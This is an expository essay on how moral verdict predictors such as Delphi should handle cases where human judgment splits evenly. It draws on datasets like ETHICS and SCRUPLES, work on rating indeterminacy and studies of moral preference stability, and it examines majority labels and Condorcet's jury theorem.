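# What a moral verdict predictor should output when human judgment is split

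## Moral verdict predictors and the four things they can output

A moral verdict predictor is a model trained to predict how people would morally judge a described case. Given "ignoring a phone call from my friend during working hours", for example, it returns a short verdict meant to match what people would answer. Researchers have used such models to filter text written by other systems and, more recently, as substitutes for human participants in psychology experiments. Nearly everyone agrees on most everyday cases, so it is clear what the model should predict. In split cases, a large share of the people asked take each side. No single verdict then represents what people judge, and whoever builds the model has to decide what it should return instead.

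### Delphi

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Its public demo received more than four million queries. A journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, followed in 2025.

The team started with a version of T5-11B, a general language model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of moral judgments. The resulting model takes free text and returns both a class (positive, negative, or "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the individual) and a phrase such as "it's rude". Its output changes with context. Killing a bear comes out as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

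The Norm Bank holds 1.7 million judgments, counted as training items rather than separate acts of judging. Most come from Social Chemistry, a dataset of some 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a story corpus. Jiang and colleagues rephrased these rules as questions, added context to them, and negated them to produce statements for the model to reject. The people who made the judgments were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and Delphi's answers reflect this. For example, it outputs "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find it unclean and offensive.

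Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on 1,000 randomly drawn, unseen items from the Norm Bank. Three raters judged whether each verdict was plausible, and the majority decided. Three raters can catch a silly answer but are too few to detect divided opinion. If a population splits evenly and the raters vote independently, all three will agree a quarter of the time, making opinion look unanimous.

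The same work compares Delphi with the general language models of its day. GPT-3 reached 60.2%, or 82.8% with thirty worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 reached 79.5% without examples. These results are too old to rank present systems. The task has lasted, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces it from purpose-built models like Delphi to general language models prompted for a judgment. Researchers also still use the old datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) works with the Norm Bank, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) prompts general models for verdicts on Norm Bank items and on quarrels from Reddit. A general model becomes a moral verdict predictor once someone asks it for people's verdict, whatever else it was trained for.

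But close agreement with human averages can be fragile. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that model and human ratings of moral scenarios were nearly identical on the original wording, but considerably less close after the researchers reworded the scenarios. People changed their ratings much more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models judge a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models mostly ranked his character as people did. But people rated his wish to help no higher when he reported the fraud than when he kept silent, while every model rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale.

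### High accuracy on easy cases

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, one source of the Norm Bank, to contain no split cases. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* introduced the benchmark, which has more than 130,000 scenarios. For its section on commonsense morality, the researchers asked crowdworkers to write one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the team threw out those with low agreement. The team took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

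ETHICS excludes cases on which human judgment is split. This is sensible for a benchmark, since an answer can't be marked without an agreed label, but it means a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles split cases.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the two skills can differ. They collected a separate set of about 1,000 contentious scenarios, on which the Reddit users had split, and checked whether their models' predictions were less confident on these than on the clear-cut ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn contentious case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn clear one; guessing gives 50%.

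| Model | Accuracy on clear-cut cases | AUROC for spotting contentious cases |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 69% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 56% |

These models are small by 2026 standards, and current ones may well do better. Still, a model could get nearly nine in ten clear cases right with almost no ability to predict which cases divide people.

It would be unfair to apply this fully to Delphi's 92.8%. ETHICS supplies only 20,948 of the Norm Bank's items, a little over 1%, and the Reddit conflicts behind Social Chemistry surely include many on which people disagree. But the overall figure does not separate contested items from easy ones.

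### Four outputs

Jiang and colleagues give "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" as an example of two competing norms, one against lying and one against hurting people. Given this query, a predictor could return any of the following (the percentages are invented).

| Output | Sample |
|---|---|
| Point prediction | "It's wrong." |
| Verdict distribution | "46% of US adults would call it wrong, 54% would not." |
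| Abstention | "No verdict on this case." |
| Indeterminacy flag | "No fact settles whether this lie is wrong." |

A point prediction gives only a single verdict. Delphi uses this format, and its output looks the same whether its builders would expect 99% or 51% of people to agree.

A verdict distribution gives the share of a stated population that holds each verdict. A figure such as "46%" is not a forecast unless the population is specified. A distribution produced by a model is not always a verdict distribution. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) has models answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale and, for all but one model, records the probability the model gives to each of the seven digits as the first token of its answer. These probabilities describe the model's own next token. Whether they match the spread of answers in some group of people has to be tested separately, and there is reason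 to doubt that they do, since *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work in which models gave almost deterministic preferences where human responses were graded.

An abstention withholds the verdict and does not by itself explain why. The model may have too little information, or its builders may have decided that it should avoid certain subjects. The Reddit forum mentioned above has a similar option, "more information required", as one of its five possible verdicts, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* gives the models the same five options.

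The indeterminacy flag is the odd one out, because it is not about people's answers. It is a statement about the moral question itself, namely that the question is indeterminate: no fact settles it either way. People could be unanimous and the flag still correct, or bitterly opposed and the flag mistaken. Delphi has no such output. Its "discretionary" class may look like one, but to call an act discretionary is to say that a person may do it or leave it, and that is a perfectly definite verdict. (When scoring Delphi on two classes instead of three, the team counted "discretionary" together with "positive".)

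### A forecast and a moral claim

Any of these outputs can be read as a forecast or as a moral claim. As a forecast, "it's wrong" means that people of a certain kind would call the act wrong. As a moral claim, it means that the act is wrong. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the claim that abandoning babies is bad, which is about how to behave, from the fact that people think it is bad. They intend Delphi's outputs as forecasts and compare them to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in many countries believe without endorsing those beliefs. They also state that they do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions.

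The difficulty is that the predictor displays "it's wrong" rather than "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", so a reader who has asked for advice will naturally take it as advice.

The two readings also call for different tests. We can check a forecast by asking people, and it may be true of one population and false of another. When Hendrycks and colleagues had Indian annotators label the commonsense part of ETHICS, 93.9% of their answers matched the existing labels, so some disagreement remained even on cases chosen for being clear. A survey cannot settle a moral claim unless one assumes that the majority is right.

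Even the Delphi team moved between the two. To look for bias, Jiang and colleagues ran Delphi on 8,094 prompts built from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. This is a reasonable test, but its standard is the Declaration rather than the crowdworkers' opinions. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the prompts. When "have the right" was changed to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the original failures may have been descriptions of how poor people are in fact treated.

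How to interpret a general language model's output depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents models with dilemmas about reporting a wrongdoer, varying how close the wrongdoer is to the witness, and asks three questions: what is morally right, what people would do, and what the model itself would decide. None of these questions asks for a prediction of what people would judge right, which is different from what they would do.

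If a predictor outputs "50% of people would call this wrong" and a careful survey finds exactly that, the forecast is accurate. But it is not a moral verdict, because it does not classify the act as wrong or permissible. Nor does it mean that the act is half wrong.

Could one at least treat the figure as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and conclude that the act is wrong with probability one half? Jiang and colleagues mention an idea that might seem to license this. If there are objective moral truths, then averaging many people's judgments might approach them, as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. Let us grant the idea in a simple form. Each of *n* people judges correctly with the same probability *r*, greater than one half, and independently of the others. If *k* of them vote "wrong", the odds that the act is wrong should be multiplied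 by

(*r* / (1 − *r*))^(2*k* − *n*).

With an even split, 2*k* equals *n*, the exponent is zero, and the odds are multiplied by one. A person who was 90% sure beforehand should still be 90% sure afterwards. So even if votes are evidence of moral truth, an exact tie provides none, and it is no reason to adopt a credence of one half. By contrast, with 100 people and *r* at 0.6, a vote of 60 to 40 multiplies the odds by more than 3,000. That figure assumes people vote independently, though, and real people are far from independent because they share upbringings and arguments.

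### Three running cases

An even split is therefore the hardest test of what a predictor should output. In each of the three cases that follow, we assume that 1,000 people have read a description of an act and answered whether it is wrong, with 500 saying yes and 500 saying no.

*The forgotten promise.* Anna is about to vote in the election for president of her political party. Long ago, late at a party, she told Mary that she would support her. She has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. Neither Anna nor Mary can remember whether Anna promised her vote or only said she was leaning that way, and nobody else was listening. The people polled agree that Anna must vote for Mary if she promised and is free to vote for Fred if she did not. Would it be wrong for Anna to vote for Fred?

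In *the half-promise*, everything is as before, except that everyone remembers the evening perfectly. Anna's exact words were ambiguous, and the amount she had drunk was neither clearly too much for a binding promise nor clearly little enough. It is still a borderline case of promising, even though all the facts are known.

Both cases are adapted from Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017). Williams took the forgotten promise from the philosophers Michael Smith and Frank Jackson and devised the borderline version as its counterpart. Williams leaves open whether our uncertainty about the borderline case is the same kind as everyday uncertainty about facts.

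In the assisted death case, a dying man of sound mind asks his daughter to help him end his life, and she does. Nobody disputes what happened or what he wanted. Half of the people polled think she did wrong and half think she did not. They have thought about the subject for years and would answer the same way next month. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded a similar topic, mercy killing, from ETHICS.

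A predictor that forecast all three polls without error would return 50–50 each time, even though people are divided for different reasons. They disagree about Anna's forgotten promise because a fact has been lost, about her half-promise because the concept involved is vague, and about the daughter because their convictions conflict.

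## What can lie behind an even split

A vote of 500 to 500 records people's verdicts but not their reasons. An even split has at least six possible causes, and several of them can be present in one poll.

| Source | What happens | How a pollster could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | People fill a gap in the description with different guesses | Ask what they assumed, or offer "I need to know more" |
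| Different readings | People take a word in the question in different senses | Ask them to put the question in their own words |
| Settled disagreement | People agree on the facts and the words, but their convictions differ | Ask again later; the same people give the same answers |
| Wavering | One person answers differently on different days | Ask again later; people switch |
| Careless answers | People click without reading, or misread | Add questions with an obvious answer |
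| Forced picks | People find both answers reasonable but may tick only one | Let them tick both |

### Missing facts and different readings

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why a question can have more than one correct response. The question may be ambiguous, with too little context to work out what the speaker meant, or vague, because it uses a poorly defined concept. The paper is about testing language models, but moral polls have both problems. If a poll says that Anna told Mary she would support her, one reader may picture a solemn promise and another a friendly remark over drinks. They can then give opposite answers without disagreeing about promises.

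Adding detail usually fixes this, but not in the case of Anna's forgotten promise, where there is no detail to add. Respondents have to judge what Anna may do while she does not know whether she promised, and some will probably answer an easier question instead, such as what she may do if she did promise. In the half-promise case, a pollster could stipulate that ambiguous words after several drinks count as a promise, but that would decide the question people are unsure about.

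Gaps in a description can also make a single person inconsistent. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a donated kidney, points out that someone may assume one thing about a missing detail today and another tomorrow. Some participants also changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to take those hours into account as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

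### From reasonable answers to recorded answers

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, give a model that separates some of these sources. They study how to use human ratings to check a judge system, a language model that rates the output of other AI systems in place of people. Their arithmetic applies to any poll with a fixed list of answers.

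The model starts from the response set, meaning all the answers one person regards as reasonable. A yes/no question allows three response sets: "yes" only, "no" only, and both. Three quantities then relate people's response sets to the recorded vote.

1. The distribution *θ* gives the share of the population that holds each response set, when people consider the question carefully.
2. The error matrix *E* gives the probability that a person who holds one response set reports another, through inattention for example. Multiplying gives *Eθ*, the response sets that people would report if they could tick several answers.
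3. The matrix *F* gives the probability that a person who would report a certain set picks each answer when only one tick is allowed.

The observed shares of the vote, *O*, are therefore

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

For a yes/no question, *F* has two rows and three columns.

| | Holds "yes" only | Holds "no" only | Holds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "yes" | 1 | 0 | *f* |
| Picks "no" | 0 | 1 | 1 − *f* |

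A person who finds only one answer reasonable picks it, while a person who finds both reasonable picks "yes" with probability *f*. If nobody makes errors, the share of "yes" votes equals the share of people who find only "yes" reasonable, plus *f* times the share who find both reasonable.

In the model, errors and picks are assumed to depend on the case and the response set, but not on the respondent. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice. It very likely fails in moral polls, because among people who find both answers reasonable, some may habitually pick the stricter one and others the more lenient one.

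A second limitation is that *θ* combines missing facts, different readings and settled convictions. Someone who answers "yes" because she imagined a solemn promise counts as "yes only", and so does someone who answers "yes" on principle. The model isolates errors and forced picks, but it doesn't distinguish among the other causes in the table above.

### Three populations with the same vote

Suppose 100 people say whether an act is wrong. Nobody makes errors, and those who find both answers reasonable toss a coin, so *f* is one half.

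| Population | "Yes" only | "No" only | Both | Expected "yes" votes | "Yes" ticks if people may tick both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Mixed | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 80 |

All three populations yield 50–50 on average. In the divided population, everyone thinks that half of the others are mistaken. In the undecided population, nobody thinks so, and the whole split comes from the instruction to tick one box. (Guerdan and colleagues call this "rating indeterminacy", but the term describes raters who find several ratings reasonable, not a moral question that no fact settles.)

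The coin toss is a convenient assumption, but the results depend on it. If people who hold both answers pick "yes" 70% of the time instead, "yes" still gets 50 votes in the divided population, but it gets 62 in the mixed population and 70 in the undecided one. An even vote can also hide an imbalance in firm views. If 20 people hold only "yes", 50 hold only "no", and 30 hold both but all pick "yes" to be on the safe side, the vote is 50–50 even though firm opponents of "yes" outnumber firm supporters by five to two.

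Errors can also produce an even split, but some kinds do so more easily than others. Suppose 80 of 100 people think the act wrong, and a fifth of all respondents click at random. The expected result is still 74 votes for "wrong", and it would fall to 50 only if all 100 people clicked at random. Misreading can shift the result further. If the question contains a confusing negation and three in eight of the people who think the act wrong misread it, 30 of the 80 votes move across and the poll ends at 50–50. Carelessness is therefore an implausible explanation of an even split in a well-run poll, but a badly worded question is a plausible one.

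Guerdan and colleagues prove that no statistical method can recover the distribution of response sets from forced-choice shares alone. Even without errors, the distribution can be worked out from the votes only if the list of answers has a separate option for every response set, in which case they call the task fully specified. In the yes/no case, the vote gives only one number, the share of "yes", since the share of "no" follows from it. But there are three unknowns, two for the distribution of response sets plus *f*. Infinitely many populations therefore fit the same vote, and polling more people only measures the one number more exactly.

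To remedy this, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and instructing people to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The instruction is essential because without it, some people will choose "maybe" because they lack a fact, some because they haven't made up their minds and some because they would rather not say, so the "maybe" answers will also be a mixture.

### A test with toxic comments

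Guerdan and colleagues also tested whether this matters when choosing between models. They used eight commercial language models and 11 existing rating tasks, one of which was to judge whether an online comment is toxic. Each model rated every item ten times in a format that allowed only one answer and ten times in a format that allowed all reasonable answers.

On the toxicity task, the usual check, which compares forced choices with forced choices, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight models. When Guerdan and colleagues compared response sets instead, Mistral Small came first. They scored the models by decision consistency, the share of comments on which a model and the human raters lead to the same decision to allow or suppress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30% worse than Mistral Small, so a company that relied on the usual check would have chosen the worse model.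 The final conference version of the paper covers nine models and reports a largest loss of 31% across its tasks.

These results depend on an assumption about how the human raters would have answered without a forced choice. The existing datasets contained only their forced choices, so their response sets were unknown and the researchers had to construct them. They assumed that a person who picked the negative answer ("not toxic", say) would also have ticked the positive one with some probability *β*, and they repeated the analysis for a range of values. To get a realistic range, they measured the same quantity in the models, where it varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 on a task about the fluency of summaries. When they set *β* low for the human raters, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the response-set measure. The gap widened when *β* reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

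So the study shows how badly the usual check can go wrong if people often find both answers reasonable, but it does not establish how often they do. Finding that out takes little data. In the experiments, 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate *F* and select models almost as good as those chosen with full knowledge of it. Someone building a moral verdict predictor on old forced-choice data could do the same by going back to a few raters and asking which answers they would accept.

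### What the answer options leave out

Polls often offer two answers because two are easy to count. The Reddit forum used for ETHICS offers five, which shows what a two-answer format misses. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, collected 32,766 anecdotes from this forum with 626,714 judgments by its members. In a sample of 2,500 anecdotes with some 52,000 judgments, the answers were as follows.

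| Answer | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| The author is in the wrong | 29.8% |
| The other person is in the wrong | 54.4% |
| Everybody is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| Nobody is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| Need more information | 2.1% |

The last three rows add up to 15.8% of judgments. A dataset with only two labels has to drop these judgments or merge them with others. If the label is whether the author did wrong, "everybody" joins "author", and "nobody" joins "other". Two different disputes can then produce the same 50–50 split on whether the author was wrong. Voters may disagree about who is to blame, with half blaming the author and half her sister, or about whether anyone is, with half thinking both sisters behaved badly and half thinking neither did.

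"Need more information" is the only one of the five answers that directly indicates a missing fact. Its 2.1% share is probably an undercount. Lourie and colleagues used a program to find the forum's abbreviations in comments, and in a hand-checked sample it found only 78% of the requests for information, its lowest rate for any of the five answers. Members who lack a fact can also guess it and vote, and the data don't distinguish them from members who felt they knew enough.

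Even with five answers, the task is not fully specified. A voter who hesitates between blaming the author and blaming the other person has no option that fits. "Nobody is in the wrong" does not express that hesitation, because it is a definite verdict that a voter may be quite sure of. Five answers give 31 possible response sets, and the forum lets voters express only five of them.

Whatever the format, an even split can also arise by chance when there are few votes. The median anecdote in *SCRUPLES* has eight. If people vote independently, eight votes will split 4–4 with a probability of 27% when the wider community is evenly divided, and 14% when it leans 70 to 30. A tie among eight voters is thus only about twice as likely in an evenly divided community as in one with a clear majority. Models trained on the forum's votes have the same problem. The polls of 1,000 in the three running cases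 do not, since chance would rarely move their result by more than three percentage points.

### Asking the same people again

Forced choices reveal more if the same people make them twice. In the divided population above, nobody changes sides. If each undecided person tosses the coin again, about 50 of 100 people change sides in the undecided population and about 30 in the mixed one. The total stays near 50–50 in all three populations, so the difference shows only when each person's two answers are compared.

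Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found that 8–20% of participants switched between "should" and "should not" in sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where one can save several people by letting or making someone else die. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) cite this result and test whether it holds for a choice between two patients who need the same kidney.

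The researchers ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks. The same six choices appeared in every session. Three were meant to be easy, with nearly everyone on one side, and three were meant to divide people. To stop participants from recognising them, the researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the details. They analysed 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, leaving out those who had answered fewer than half of the questions. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that agreed with that person's more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%.

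Stability was 99% or higher on the easy choices and 86–88% on the three divisive choices in the second study. The most evenly split of these was between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, and one who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Across all answers, 52.9% favoured the first patient, and the average stability was 86.4%.

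This is close to an ideal case for explaining a split, because we have data on both the division between people and the wavering within each person. If all 52 participants had answered by coin toss, their measured stability would have been around 60% rather than 50%, because the measure counts whichever side came up more often. The observed figure was far higher, at about 86%. Most people had a side and mostly kept to it, and the sides were nearly equal in size. But the same average would result if a third of the participants tossed coins and the rest never changed their answers, or if everyone strayed from their usual answer one time in seven. Individual scores on the divisive choices ranged from 50% to 100%, so people did differ in stability, and only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six repeated choices.

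The evidence suggests that the unstable answers were not careless. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as a question about a patient who would lose a decade of life by getting the kidney. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In the nearly even case, they averaged 13.7 seconds on these answers and 9.1 seconds on the others. Still, ten seconds is not long for a decision about who gets a kidney, and we can learn little from the study about how stable people's answers would be after real reflection.

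A better explanation is that people waver when they value the two options about equally. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each detail, then used those weights to score both patients. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (stability and the difference in scores had a correlation of 0.43). The number of details on which the patients differed did not explain the wavering, since in one of the easy choices they differed on all five and answers were still 99% stable.

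The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and checked how often two such models would choose the same patient. In the second study, models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 79.6% of all comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Part of the disagreement comes from the limited data in one session, because models of an imaginary respondent who follows a fixed rule perfectly agreed on only 88.6%. The models compared between people were also trained on all of each person's sessions, which probably raised their agreement a little. Even so, models of the same person on different days disagreed almost as often as models of two different people.

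### Noise or a change of mind

The obvious weakness of these studies is that they are small. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, and the analysis covers the 404 of these who completed at least three of the five sessions. People who return for a third session may well be more conscientious than those who do not, so the results could understate how much the general public wavers.

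Keswani and colleagues designed the six repeated choices to vary in difficulty. In the easiest, one detail favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the harder ones, either two details favoured each patient and the rest were equal, or four favoured each. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time depending on the choice, and more often on the harder ones. This time the researchers estimated each person's weights only from choices that did not repeat, so the link between how close the options were and how often people changed their answers does not come from using the same answers twice.

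They then asked whether a changed answer reflects noise or a new view, which matters for what a predictor should learn. Models trained on separate sessions from the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Steady noise should affect sessions on neighbouring days as much as sessions a week apart, so something was changing over time. Some participants seem to have simplified their judgments, taking fewer details into account in later sessions. For others, the changes looked random.

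A person may simplify how they decide because they have worked out after 100 choices that only two details matter, or because they have grown tired of reading the other six. Keswani and colleagues hold that a system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, which seems right, but the system can't distinguish them from choices alone. Models trained to predict participants' choices had error rates 5–16% higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable participants.

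The share of votes can stay stable even when individuals change their answers. If as many people switch in one direction as in the other, a forecast of 50–50 will be as good next week as today. Boerstler and colleagues point out that they measured the stability of individuals, not of the aggregate. A predictor could forecast a population's vote very well and still be unable to predict how a particular person will answer next week, because that person doesn't know yet either.

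### Order effects and indecision

The survey itself causes some switching. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments roughly as much as the other participants'. So when experts are divided, they may not hold firm convictions, even about cases they think about for a living.

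Order effects can produce an even split out of two lopsided ones. Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong when they read it after a milder case, and 40% do when they read it after a worse one. A pollster who randomises the order will report 50–50, which is the correct average but not the result of either order alone. Boerstler and colleagues changed the order of patients and details between presentations, so order effects may also explain some of the wavering they recorded.

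In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), McElfresh and colleagues observe that people often have no strict preference between two options, especially when the choice is a moral one. They may be undecided because the options are too similar, for instance, or because the considerations pull in opposite directions. The researchers turned such explanations into mathematical models and tested them on survey answers about hypothetical organ allocation. The models cover both people who are allowed to say they are undecided and people who have to choose.

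*F* describes that second group. Guerdan and colleagues treat how people pick from their response set as a quantity to estimate, without asking why they pick that way. A theory of indecision could supply the reasons, which affect how far an estimate carries over to new cases. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may happily toss a coin, but someone who thinks both answers about the assisted death are defensible may refuse to toss one and answer "wrong" every time because that seems safer.

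## A single verdict

To build a model that makes point predictions, developers usually start by reducing the votes on each training case to a majority label, the answer that got the most votes. If five of eight people call an act wrong, the label is "wrong" and the other three votes disappear. The model is then trained to give the label a high probability. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write down the usual training objective, known as cross-entropy loss:

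−∑ log *p*(*j* | *s*).

Here *s* is the description of a case, *j* is the judgment attached to it, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that judgment. Training lowers the sum over all cases. For a new case, the model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and the system displays the most probable one.

This procedure discards the size of the majority twice, first in the label and then in the output.

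There is a good reason to name the majority verdict, though. Suppose a share *p* of the population calls an act wrong, and we score a predictor by checking its verdict against that of one randomly drawn person. If the predictor answers "wrong" with probability *t*, its expected accuracy is

*tp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *t*(2*p* − 1).

Suppose a share *p* of people judge an act wrong, and a predictor is scored against the judgment of one person chosen at random. If *p* is above one half, the predictor's expected accuracy rises the more often it answers "wrong", so it does best by giving that answer every time. Its expected accuracy is then *p*. If 55% of people judge the act wrong, always answering "wrong" still errs 45% of the time, and any other policy errs more often. Scored against the population's majority label, however, the same answer is 100% accurate. An accuracy figure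 for split cases therefore means little unless we know whether the researchers scored against individual judgments or the majority label.

### Labels from a few votes

A majority label is also only an estimate of what the wider population thinks. Take a case on which 55% of people hold one view, and ask eight of them, the median number of votes in *SCRUPLES*. The probability that exactly *k* of the eight hold the majority view is

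C(8, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(8 − *k*),

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from eight.

| Votes for the view that 55% hold | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 17.2% |
| 4 (a tie) | 26.3% |
| 5 or more | 47.7% |

The first four rows add up to 26%, so the label names the minority view about a quarter of the time. Another quarter or so are ties, and the label is correct slightly less than half the time. Getting the right label with 95% probability would take about 270 votes, or about 6,800 if the true share were 51%. In the three running cases, where 1,000 people split 500–500, the next person to answer would decide the label.

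Jiang and colleagues had five annotators judge each query in a test set of difficult queries from Delphi's public demo, and treated the majority's answer as correct. They reported results separately for "certain" queries, on which all five annotators agreed, and "ambiguous" ones, on which they did not. The team argues that accuracy is a solid basis for finding the model that best reflects average human judgment, "especially in morally ambiguous cases".

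When opinion is closely split, the majority vote of five annotators often misses the population's majority view. If the population divides 55–45, most of a random sample of five will hold the minority view 41% of the time. A model that always predicted the population's majority would therefore score 59% on such cases, and one that was always wrong would score 41%. With enough queries the better model still scores higher, but a true difference of ten percentage points shrinks to about two. Sorting queries by how much the annotators agree is also imprecise, since five annotators will be unanimous only a third of the time when 80% of the population agree.

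### Where Delphi loses accuracy

Delphi's accuracy depends heavily on how many classes its verdicts are sorted into. Jiang and colleagues measured 80.4% accuracy when they kept "good", "discretionary" and "bad" apart, and 94.5% when they merged the first two. Merging removes only confusions between the merged classes, so about 72% of Delphi's errors on the three-way task were confusions between "good" and "discretionary".

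Jiang and colleagues merged these classes because many discretionary acts have little moral significance, so the boundary between the two is not always clear. Merging them is reasonable for testing whether the model recognises wrongdoing, but it can hide important disagreements. In the assisted death case, one person may think that the daughter did something admirable and another that the choice was hers to make. The two-class score counts these judgments as agreeing.

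Accuracy alone also can't show how many of the three-way errors come from the model failing to learn the boundary and how many come from people disagreeing about where it is. If another crowdworker would have chosen a different label for one item in five, even a perfect predictor would score only about 80% against individual crowdworkers.

The easy part of the task takes little training data. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy on the Norm Bank with 0.1% of the training examples and 93.2% with all of them.

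### Condorcet's jury theorem

So far, the majority verdict has been a forecast of what people say. The best argument for also trusting it as a moral claim is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. (One can also defend majority rule as a fair compromise, but that does not make the majority right.) Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of odds, that exactly one of two answers is correct and that each voter independently picks it with probability *r*. If *r* is greater than one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

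This is because adding two voters to an odd-numbered group can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. In that case the other votes cancel out, leaving one voter who decides the result. The probability that this voter is wrong and both new voters are right is (1 − *r*)*r*², and the probability of the reverse is *r*(1 − *r*)². The first is larger whenever *r* is above one half, so the new voters are more likely to correct an error than to cause one.

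If each of 101 voters is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. People who are barely better than chance individually can therefore be fairly reliable together, which would be useful for a moral verdict predictor. But if each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

The theorem also depends on independent errors. Suppose the 101 voters take their opinions from three newspapers with about equal readerships, and each newspaper is right 55% of the time. Any two newspapers that agree then decide the vote, so the majority is right only 57% of the time, even if more readers of the same newspapers are counted.

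Finally, there must be a fact for the voters to be right about, because otherwise *r* has no meaning. If the half-promise case is indeterminate, no answer is correct, so a larger poll cannot get closer to one. In the forgotten-promise case there is a fact, but the people polled have no evidence about what Anna said that evening. If they are guessing whether she promised, *r* is one half, and the majority of a thousand voters is no more likely to be right than a single voter.

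Of the three cases, the theorem is most likely to apply to assisted death, at least for those who think there is a moral truth about it. But the even split is evidence that the theorem's conditions do not hold. If 1,000 independent voters were each right 55% of the time, 500 or fewer would vote correctly in less than one poll in a thousand. So when a large poll splits evenly, the voters are much more likely to be no better than chance on this question, or not to be independent.

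### Averaged opinions as norms

Talat and colleagues reject the analogy between moral judgment and estimation altogether. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that treating the two alike is a category error, because the weight of an ox has a single answer that anyone can verify and morality does not.

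This argument conflates having no verifiable answer with having no answer. Condorcet's theorem only requires that an answer exist, even if nobody can verify it. But the lack of verification is still a serious problem. We can check whether people are good at guessing the weight of an ox, but for moral questions we have no agreed way of telling whether *r* is 0.55 or 0.45, and so whether the majority is probably right or probably wrong. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which has majority support in parts of Europe. A model trained on majority labels from those places could learn to label it acceptable.

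Talat and colleagues mainly criticize systems like Delphi for turning averaged opinions into norms. A moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that produces them is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. Societies also revise their norms through debate, as they did with slavery, but people can't argue with a model or hold it to account. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy" because it appeals to majority opinion without letting anyone take part.

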